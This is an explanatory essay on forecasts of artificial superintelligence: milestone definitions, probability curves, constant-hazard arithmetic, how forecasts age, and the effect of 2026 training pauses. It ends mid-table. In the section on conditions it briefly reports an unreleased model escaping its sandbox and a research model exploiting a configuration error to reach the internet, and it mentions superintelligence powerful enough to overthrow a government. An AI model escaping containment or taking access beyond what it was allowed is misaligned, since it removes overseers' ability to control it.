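# Expert timelines for artificial superintelligence: comparing them, reading them and deciding how far to defer to them

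## What a superintelligence timeline is and which milestone it dates

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, and researchers, company heads and professional forecasters disagree about when it will, if it ever does. A timeline is an estimate of that date. Some timelines give a single year, some give a probability by a date ("a 25 percent chance by 2030"), and a few give a full probability curve. People were making AI forecasts before today's AI industry existed. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. This history comes from *AI Futures Model* (2025), an essay that accompanies a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group whose definitions many others now use.

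Much of the disagreement is about which event is being dated. The same essay cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These dates are 69 years apart, though most people would think the two descriptions mean much the same thing.

### A timeline is a distribution

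A careful forecaster's timeline divides 100 percent probability among the possible dates, usually with some left for "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50 percent chance, the 10th percentile is the date by which they give it a 10 percent chance, and the mode is the year they consider most likely.

The spread in AI forecasts is nearly always lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, put his 10th percentile for an "automated coder" (roughly, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's programmers) at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. The gap between the first two dates is five years, compared with more than fifty between the last two. The yearly figures in this table are invented for illustration, but they fit his three percentiles.

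| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 to mid-2027 | 10% | 10% |
| Year to mid-2028 | 7% | 17% |
| Year to mid-2029 | 11% | 28% |
| Year to mid-2030 | 9% | 37% |
| Year to mid-2031 | 7% | 44% |
| Year to mid-2032 | 6% | 50% |
| Mid-2032 to 2085 | 40% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year here is the one that ends in mid-2029. Yet when that year is over, the forecaster still thinks it 72 percent likely that no automated coder has arrived. The mode depends only on which year has the tallest bar. The median depends on all the bars, and the long run of small chances after 2032 pushes it three years later than the mode. (The average date is no help at all: any probability on "never" makes it infinite, which is one reason forecasters quote medians.)

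The best-known example of the confusion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers thought the authors expected it by then. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecaster's "modal" date may not be the year they consider most likely. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later gave his own views in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He put the chance of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, then described a "modal scenario" with a date of about 2031. But a quarter of his probability falls by 2027 and only another quarter in the seven years after that, so 2031 is probably not his most likely year. It makes more sense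 as the date in a representative story.

### What has gone into the number

Two people can assess the same arguments identically and still publish different probabilities if only one of them adjusts for what other people think. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence they have assessed, without counting other people's views as evidence. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after also considering those views and the limits of their own models.

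A modeller's own forecast can differ from the model's output, and the two are easy to confuse. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published both. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland set his own median later, at mid-2032, mostly because he suspected the model contained mistakes he could not identify, and partly because it left out possible shortages of training data. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo felt that progress was faster than the model implied, but decided his intuition was probably wrong, so he kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides.

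The inputs to a forecaster's model can also reflect other people's opinions. For the August 2026 version of the model, Kokotajlo needed to know how fast the speed-up that programmers get from AI is growing. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic implied, after a correction, that it was doubling about every three and a half months (strictly, the part of the speed-up above 1x was). He entered five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher whose sense was that the doubling is slower. A model run with Kokotajlo's parameters therefore partly reflects Lifland's view. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the project's timelines and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones, so anyone who treats Alexander's and Lifland's forecasts as independent is to some extent counting Lifland twice.

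### Forecasts of this world and forecasts of a faster one

When somebody says that ASI has a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, they may mean that this is how likely it is to happen, or how likely it would be if nobody slowed AI development down. The difference matters a good deal, and the forecasters have been vague about which they mean.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) included an "all-things-considered" forecast of what would happen, allowing for outside influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. Sixteen months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they had been unclear. Their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided to forecast what happens "conditional on things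 going as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were. Some of the change between the project's 2025 and 2026 numbers may therefore reflect a change in the question.

The wording changed again in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasts "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is close to the August condition but not identical. A war that cut off the supply of chips would slow development without anyone deciding to slow it, and it is unclear whether either condition is meant to exclude that. Under either wording, a forecaster who thinks a slowdown has a real chance of happening should give a lower figure for the actual world.

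### From the automated coder upwards

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, is the term most people know, but it is the least reliable guide to what a forecaster means. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, uses it for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Alexander sets the bar at 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had mostly stopped using the term, except to refer loosely to a group of milestones, but its August 2026 charts use it for AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything. AGI as some forecasters define it is well on the way to what others call superintelligence, so the narrower milestones below are worth learning.

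The lowest of them is the automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model's formal definition, an AI is an AC if a present-day company that removed all its human coders and let the AI use 5 percent of its computing power would work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Both definitions compare a company with only AIs to one with only humans, so an AI could meet them while human coders still had something to add. The project's shorthand, "full automation of coding", suggests the stronger condition that humans have nothing left to add. As a rough indication of how far away an AC was, Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI was making programmers about twice as fast and that an AC would correspond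 to about twenty times.

Forecasts from early 2025 often concern an older and harder milestone, the superhuman coder. This is an AI that can match a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times faster. Comparing a 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder with a 2026 forecast for an AC will overstate or understate how much the forecaster changed their mind.

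The next milestone is the full automation of AI research. That work consists of writing code for experiments and what the project calls research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AC that also has the research taste of the company's best researcher. In the November 2026 wording, a company with a SAR would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the milestone after that, exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher. Either system could transform the pace of AI development but might not be useful in other settings, such as a hospital or a court.

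Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In February 2025 he compared it to a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, possibly by 2026 or 2027. The image describes both quality (geniuses) and quantity (a country of them) but gives no test for either. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives its own operational definition of "powerful AI" so that events could prove Anthropic's prediction true or false. On this ladder, the country of geniuses probably belongs near the next rung, since a genius is at least a top expert, but that placement is a guess.

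The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project tests for this with a thought experiment in which the system is placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95 percent of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half the country's AI-relevant computing power. The test covers only what the system could do, and employers might take years to let it do those jobs.

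### Two bars for superintelligence

The project's definition of ASI sets a higher standard than the TED-AI test. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the ASI and the best humans has to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

"Twice the gap" needs a scale, and the project supplies one, spelling it out for AI researchers and referring back to it for ASI. Imagine drawing people without end from whatever process produced the relevant human population, as if from parallel Earths. Find the percentile *p* that the AI would occupy among them. Convert that percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median with the inverse of the normal distribution, *s* = Φ⁻¹(*p*). The condition is then

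*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)].

The median sits at zero on this scale, so an ASI has to be three times as many standard deviations above it as the best human. Suppose the best human at some task is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. The ASI would then have to be at about 14.3, a level expected less than once in 10⁴⁵ random draws. Nobody can look up such a percentile, so although the formula makes the idea consistent, whether a given system has passed will remain a matter of judgement. The "median professional" is also hypothetical. It is the median of everyone who takes the SAT, the American college admissions test, if they had all trained for the job. The project defines it this way so that the bar does not depend on the size or quality of a particular profession.

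Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To make this more concrete, they ask for at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and takes a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle win any contest by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues considered but rejected a stricter standard, under which a large group of humans working with the system would do no better than the system alone.

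The two bars seem to measure different things, so the second is not simply higher than the first, even though a research field is more capable than any one person in it. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A vast number of well-coordinated TED-AI copies, none better than the best human, might therefore outdo a whole field's decade of work and count as ASI for them, while falling far short of the AI Futures Project's standard. Conversely, one system with superb judgement that was too expensive to run in many copies could meet the project's standard but fail to outdo a field of tens of thousands of people. Genewein and colleagues do place expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks between their AGI and their ASI, and grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence already.

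Others use the word for different events. Alexander separates AI that is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90 percent of fields (it can be a different AI for each field) from what he calls Bostromian superintelligence, which could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own labs and factories. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a standard of power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in his interview *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year of November 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also from November 2026, uses "superintelligence" loosely enough to cover a SAR. He lists other things that people may be counting down to, including the point after which human decisions can no longer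 change the outcome and the point at which everyone is dead.

### Where the order is in doubt

The definitions fix part of the order of these milestones. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, and an ASI must pass a harder version of the TED-AI test. The definitions don't settle whether a SIAR or a TED-AI comes first, and the project warns that its model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. Zvi expects a SAR to lead quickly to the later milestones because it would be put to work building better AIs, but people can accept the definitions and still reject that forecast.

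There are signs that even the earliest skills may not arrive in the expected order. Brendan Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. In the timelines model, taste is still missing after coding is automated. Halstead also thought that what he calls "epistemics and alignment" might be the bottleneck for the AC itself.

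One forecaster can have a shorter timeline than another to one milestone and a longer timeline to a different one, so any comparison between them has to name the milestone. In the comments on a LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader first put himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. When he looked more closely at his numbers, he found that he was near Lifland on both milestones, with a shorter timeline to the AC and a longer one to TED-AI.

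Alexander expects AI to take longer to spread through half of knowledge work than to get from his AGI to genius level, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil, an economist of AI, gave about a 20 percent chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. He may expect a long wait between the two events, but the figures could equally well be two points on one lopsided distribution.

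### A brilliant mathematician that cannot finish ordinary work

By late 2026, a system that outperformed experts in mathematics but failed at ordinary long tasks was hardly hypothetical. Genewein and colleagues list among the achievements of current AI a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question on the motion of fluids. They also list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That is a commentator's account and deserves some caution until specialists have assessed it.

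In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task AI could handle in OpenAI's own work at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the standard benchmark chart predicted. He attributes part of the discrepancy to selection, because benchmarks need answers that a machine can grade and so favour clear-cut tasks. Formal mathematics is about as easy to grade as any work, which may be why AI has progressed so much further there. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but still thinks it naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. He blames the models' lack of basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive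 self-improvement*, 2026).

Here is how such a system fares against the definitions.

| Milestone | Does the system pass? |
| --- | --- |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Depends on how one counts "most cognitive tasks" |
| AGI, Astral Codex Ten | No: few knowledge-work jobs consist of proofs |
| Automated coder | Only if long coding projects are an exception to its weakness |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No, unless it can also code and choose experiments |
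| TED-AI | No: it cannot do 95 percent of remote jobs |
| ASI, AI Futures Project | No, for the same reason |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | No, however far ahead it is in mathematics |
| Superintelligence in Christiano's sense | Depends on which other skills it has |

The first row is awkward because it depends on what counts as a task. The system may already beat the median human on most tasks if a task is something like an exam question, but on very few if a task is a week of somebody's job. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" has the same weakness, which the AI Futures Project mostly avoids by counting jobs. Genewein and colleagues expressly exclude systems like AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, so a system that was superhuman only at mathematics would not count as ASI under their definition either.

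The last row is also awkward because a standard of power does not require breadth. A system that was very bad at routine office work but extraordinarily good at hacking and persuasion might meet Christiano's standard while failing every test based on jobs. Someone who tracks only the share of jobs that AI can do could miss such a system.

### What to ask of a stated timeline

Take the claim that there is "a 25 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030". Before comparing it with anyone else's figure, a reader should ask:

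- Which milestone? A SAR, a TED-AI and an ASI can all go by the name of superintelligence. It helps to ask what the system would have to do, and whether the mathematician above would count.
- By what exact date? "By 2030" can mean before 1 January 2030 or by 31 December. In the illustrative table above, a single year is worth as much as 11 percentage points.
- Under what conditions? The figure may be for the world as it is, for one in which nobody deliberately slows AI down, or for one in which development goes as fast as the technology allows.
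- Stated when? Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 in November 2026, less than three months after the project's previous update. The main cause was a report by the evaluation organisation METR on how fast Anthropic was progressing.
- Whose view is it, and which kind? It may be a model's output, an independent impression or an all-things-considered view that leans on other forecasters. It may also belong to no single person. The November 2026 update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 on behalf of six authors, and a reader who quotes the middle of that range as Kokotajlo's opinion, or Lifland's, has made up a forecast.

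## What a 25 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030 implies

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a forecaster gives superintelligence a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and that everyone agrees on what would count as superintelligence. That number alone doesn't show when the forecaster thinks superintelligence will probably arrive, because forecasts that agree on it can differ about later years. "By 2030" is also ambiguous, because it could mean by the start of 2030, about 3.1 years away, or by the end, about 4.1 years away.

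### From one probability to a yearly chance

The simplest curve comes from assuming that ASI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it. That chance is the annual hazard. To find it, divide each year into *n* short slices and give ASI a chance *h*/*n* of arriving in each, where *h* is a constant rate. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*/*n*)^(*nt*), which approaches exp(−*ht*) as the slices get shorter. The chance that it has arrived is therefore

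*P*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*ht*).

Setting the chance of arrival within *t* years, 1 − exp(−*ht*), to 0.25 gives *h* = −ln(0.75)/*t*, or about 0.288/*t*. This is about 0.093 for the early deadline and 0.070 for the late one. The annual hazard, meaning the chance of arrival over a whole year, is 1 − exp(−*h*), or about 9 percent and 7 percent respectively.

The median is the time at which exp(−*ht*) falls to one half, which is 0.693/*h*. That is 7.4 years for the early deadline and 9.8 for the late one, or about 2034 and 2036, so the ambiguity in "by 2030" shifts the median by more than two years. At a constant hazard, the median is always 2.4 times as far away as the date with a 25 percent chance. On this assumption, a forecaster who says "25 percent by 2030" thinks superintelligence will probably still not have arrived in 2033, though the forecast can sound like a prediction that it is imminent.

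If the hazard is constant, a 25 percent chance of ASI by the end of 2030 implies a 10 percent chance by the middle of 2028 and a 90 percent chance only by about 2059. A constant hazard also makes the coming year the most likely single year for ASI to arrive, because it can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before then. Few forecasters believe the coming year is the most likely, which is a reason to look at other curves.

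### When the hazard rises or falls

Every row of this table gives a 25 percent chance of ASI by the end of 2030. The rows differ only in how the hazard changes from year to year.

| How the hazard changes | Chance in the first 12 months | Chance in 2030, if not before | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every year | 2% | 14% | Early 2032 |
| Rises by a fifth every year | 5% | 9% | Around the start of 2034 |
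| Stays constant | 7% | 7% | Late 2036 |
| Falls by a tenth every year | 8% | 6% | 2044 |
| Falls by a fifth every year | 9% | 5% | None: the total never passes 38% |

So the same 25 percent could come from someone who expects ASI in 2032 or from someone who thinks it will probably never arrive. Asking for a second probability, such as the chance of ASI by the end of 2040, helps a lot to tell such forecasters apart. The forecaster in the top row would call it practically certain, the one in the middle row would give 63 percent, and the one in the bottom row would give 37 percent.

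The main reason to expect the hazard to rise is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Lifland and colleagues based their November 2026 update on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, but if its estimate is roughly right and the effect keeps growing, next year's hazard should be higher than this year's.

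Uncertainty alone can make the hazard fall, even if the technology gets no harder to build. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that present methods can produce ASI at all and, if they can, a 50 percent chance that they do so by the end of 2030. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of ASI by then. If 2030 ends without ASI, the forecaster should think it only one third likely that the methods work, because that outcome was certain if they don't and only 50 percent likely if they do. The hazard falls because the forecaster now has less confidence in the methods.

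Real forecasts can combine both. Lifland's December 2025 percentiles for the automated coder imply an average hazard of about 7 percent a year until mid-2027, then 11 percent until mid-2032 and 3 percent after that. We would expect this pattern from someone who thinks the next few years are unusually favourable, perhaps because spending on AI is growing so fast, but who also suspects that something important is missing if the automated coder hasn't arrived by then.

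### How a forecast ages

People often cite forecasts long after they were made. Suppose someone said in December 2024 that ASI had a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That was 6.1 years away, so at a constant hazard the forecast implied a chance of about 4.6 percent a year. By December 2026, two of those years have passed without ASI, and the same hazard over the remaining 4.1 years gives about 17.5 percent. This is the updated forecast if its author has learned nothing except that ASI has not arrived.

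For any curve, let *F* be the probability that the forecaster originally gave to arrival by a certain date. The updated figure is then

[*F*(deadline) − *F*(today)] / [1 − *F*(today)].

The numerator removes the probability the forecaster gave to dates that have now passed, and the denominator rescales the rest so that it adds up to one. The more probability the forecaster put on the early years, the faster the forecast falls as those years pass without ASI. If the hazard doubles every year, the 25 percent would have dropped only to 24, because the forecaster gave ASI little chance of arriving in 2025 or 2026. If the hazard falls by a fifth every year, it would have dropped to 14.

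*My AI timelines*, a personal document posted to the forum LessWrong and dated 12 December 2024, is a real forecast of the right age. It gave about a 15 percent chance of ASI by 2030. Assuming a constant hazard, that chance would now be about 9 or 10 percent, depending on the deadline. But the author called most of the document guesswork and warned that small amounts of evidence could overturn the whole view, so it would be a mistake to quote 10 percent as their current estimate.

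New evidence can easily outweigh the effect of two years passing. The usual measure of its strength is how much more likely the evidence was if ASI is coming by the deadline than if it isn't. Starting from 17.5 percent, evidence that was twice as likely if ASI is coming by 2030 raises the figure to about 30 percent, and evidence that was half as likely lowers it to about 10 percent. Returning to 25 percent takes evidence that was about 1.6 times as likely. Someone who said 25 percent in December 2024 and repeats it today, with the same deadline and constant-hazard assumption, has therefore become more bullish.

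A very large change in probability requires very strong evidence. One reader replied to *My AI timelines* that the announcement of o3, an OpenAI model, had moved them to 95 percent. The reader didn't give a starting point, but someone who started at 15 percent would need evidence more than 100 times as likely in worlds where ASI arrives by 2030 as in worlds where it doesn't. A single model announcement seems unlikely to be that informative, because an impressive model in 2024 was also quite compatible with ASI arriving in 2035.

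Professional forecasters' updates are smaller but can still move a date by a year or more. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from measurements of "time horizons", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. After METR revised its time-horizon series and newly tested models kept to the fast recent trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady four-month doubling, that threefold reduction brings the date forward by a little over six months. This is a rough calculation, because the project's model does not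 assume steady doubling, but it suggests that a good part of the change came from his judgement about what an automated coder requires.

Evidence should move a forecaster only as far as it surprises them. Zvi criticizes the reaction to METR's November report on these grounds. The report led all six of the AI Futures update's authors to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Before it, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone only a 50 percent chance before 2029. Zvi thought the changes were in the right direction, but that many people were belatedly correcting earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He may be a little unfair, because companies have an interest in exaggerating their progress and an outside evaluator's estimate therefore deserves more weight.

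### The condition attached to the number

Suppose now that a forecaster thinks ASI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI development down, and a 5 percent chance if somebody does. They put the chance of a slowdown at 20 percent. Their overall figure is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

The forecaster could honestly publish either 30 percent, which assumes no slowdown, or 25 percent, which allows for one. A reader who missed that condition would think the forecaster had contradicted themselves. Each ten-point increase in the chance of a slowdown lowers the overall figure by 2.5 points. If the forecaster came to think a slowdown was as likely as not, the overall figure would drop to 17.5 percent, even if their opinion of the technology stayed the same.

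This became a practical question in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, gave forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Two days later, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Strictly, the condition was false almost as soon as the forecasts appeared. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

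On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

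The delay matters less to someone forecasting ASI. If the whole frontier slipped by six weeks, a 25 percent chance by the end of 2030 would fall to 24.4 percent at a constant hazard. If the hazard doubled every year, it would fall to 23.2 percent, because the lost weeks would be those just before the deadline, when the hazard is highest. But only one company delayed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that gives the dates as November to January, and smaller-scale research continued during that time. That research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). If a rival was going to reach ASI first anyway, the delay might not change the date at all.

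Outsiders also can't check how long the delay is. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, new models kept coming out. Anthropic's overall influence may also be to speed up development. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to spread better safety practices, and that this induces its competitors to race as well.

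The proposals for what comes next could matter more than the pauses themselves. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. If four generations of models separate today's systems from ASI, and each is delayed by the full 90 days, ASI would arrive about a year later. That would cut the 25 percent chance of ASI by 2030 to about 19.5 percent if the hazard is constant and to about 13 percent if it doubles annually. A year is close to the longest delay that four such waits would cause, because safety work would continue during them and some of what researchers learned would probably speed up the next model.

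OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the limits would loosen over time and that OpenAI suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a cap might allow AI that matches top experts at everything while holding back AI that far surpasses them. A forecaster who took the proposal seriously would lower their probability for ASI by 2030 and perhaps leave their probability for TED-AI unchanged.

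None of this establishes that the chance of a slowdown is 20 percent or any other number. Two frontier companies have shown that they will stop for weeks even when it puts them at some disadvantage, and Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. But OpenAI's September pause was over by October, and Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". It seems reasonable to conclude that the events of 2026 made mild slowdowns a good deal more likely and a long stop only slightly more likely. If so, the 5 percent in the example is too low for the typical slowdown, and the conditional and overall figures are closer than the example suggests.

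Conditions also make forecasts harder to score. If governments enforce long waits from 2027 and ASI has not arrived by the end of 2030, a forecast of "30 percent without a slowdown" can't be scored, because there was a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's November wording excludes only a "substantial" deliberate slowdown, so its condition is more likely to be met, but someone will have to decide whether a few months of enforced waiting count as substantial.

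### How little one outcome settles

A reader might equally trust two forecasters, one who gives ASI a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and one who gives it 5 percent. If ASI hasn't arrived by then, the reader should put 56 percent on the 5 percent forecaster having had the better probability, which is barely more than the original 50. The shift is small because the two forecasters had given that outcome similar chances, 95 and 75 percent, a ratio of 1.27 to 1. If ASI does arrive, the ratio is 5 to 1 in favour of the 25 percent forecaster, and the reader should put 83 percent on that forecaster having had the better probability.

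Because of this asymmetry, the evidence will probably favour the wrong forecaster even if 25 percent is exactly the right probability. There would still be a 75 percent chance that ASI does not arrive by 2030, and that outcome would slightly favour the forecaster who gave a lower probability. It would take 13 such failures on independent questions to build up odds of 20 to 1 against the bolder forecaster. Superintelligence doesn't provide nearly that many independent questions, since a missed deadline in 2030 and another in 2031 would be largely the same event.

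Extreme forecasts are much easier to test. *My AI timelines* gives a 15 percent chance, and the reader who replied gave 95 percent. If the deadline passes without ASI, that result favours the 15 percent forecast by 17 to 1. The reader attributed most of the remaining 5 percent to regulation and unprecedented global cooperation, so they would have some excuse only if such a slowdown had happened.

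The public doesn't judge forecasts by their odds. The philosopher Toby Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point from which they may complain that the event hasn't happened. He expects people to hold this against *AI 2027* when that year comes. One of his readers thought *AI 2027* should have used a later year for this reason. Another replied that someone who sees a serious risk of something happening soon should warn people even if the chance is below half. At 25 percent, the second reader seems right, provided that the warning includes the number.

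### Planning around 25 percent

A 25 percent chance of ASI by 2030 is too large to ignore, but it also means a 75 percent chance that ASI won't arrive by then. Ord (2026) compares a government minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is just as bad, because it probably won't clear up until the events are under way.

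More surprisingly, Ord argues that slow projects can still be worth starting. A book takes about five years to be planned, written, published and noticed. He gives about a one in five chance that AI will be transforming the world by then, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. He applies the same reasoning to doctorates, new research fields and new organisations. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, and a discount of a fifth won't change which is better. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI.

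The running example gives similar results. At a constant hazard, a project that produces its results at the end of 2030 has a 75 percent chance of doing so before ASI arrives, compared with 93 percent for a one-year project. The slower project therefore has to be about 24 percent more valuable to match the one-year project. A ten-year project has about a 50 percent chance, so it has to be nearly twice as valuable. These figures assume that ASI makes the project worthless, but some work would keep part of its value. A researcher trained by the project, for example, would still have their skills.

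In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader accepted many of his points but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. Part of the disagreement is about probability. The reader gave AI research a 25 percent chance of full automation within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five, so on those numbers Ord's book would keep only about half its value. (Full automation of AI research could come some time before AI transforms the world, so the loss may be smaller than that.)

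The rest of the reply is about leverage, meaning how much a given effort achieves if its target scenario comes true. The reader thought that early arrival is riskier and less prepared for, and that it is easier to aim work at a world that still resembles today's. The reader also thought that work aimed at short timelines should be fairly useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines would help less if AI arrives early.

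Suppose that work aimed at short timelines achieves *L* times as much if ASI arrives by the end of 2030 as an equal effort aimed at later arrival achieves if ASI comes later. Suppose also that short-timeline work provides a share *s* of the later-aimed work's value if ASI comes late, and that later-aimed work is useless if ASI comes early. Short-timeline work is then the better choice when 0.25*L* + 0.75*s* > 0.75, or *L* > 3(1 − *s*). This means *L* has to be more than 3 if nothing carries over, and more than 1.5 if half does. The choice therefore depends heavily on *s*, which must vary a great deal between kinds of work. Better security for model weights will be useful whenever ASI comes, but a policy designed around the current president and the current leading companies may be worth little in 2035. Ord expects the world to have different leaders by then, possibly different top AI companies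 and perhaps a China that is ahead on chips.

Ord accepts part of the case for urgency. He says AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which multiplies the value of direct work today and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He also supports governments and society hedging against early arrival, and suspects only that people already working on AI risk may be betting on it instead of hedging. Another reader disputed that, arguing that far too much effort goes into making AI safe by a fixed date and too little into moving the date.

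## What named researchers forecast

Few of the people quoted on superintelligence have published a forecast of it. Most have forecast something that should come earlier, such as AI that can do most office jobs. Several of the best known give a date or a general sentiment but no probability.

The first five rows of the table below are about superintelligence, and the rest are about earlier milestones. "By 2030" means by the end of that year. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster whose work on AI timelines influenced many of the others in the table. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years.

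| Person | Date of statement | Milestone | Chance by 2030, or nearest figure | Median | 80 percent interval | Conditions |
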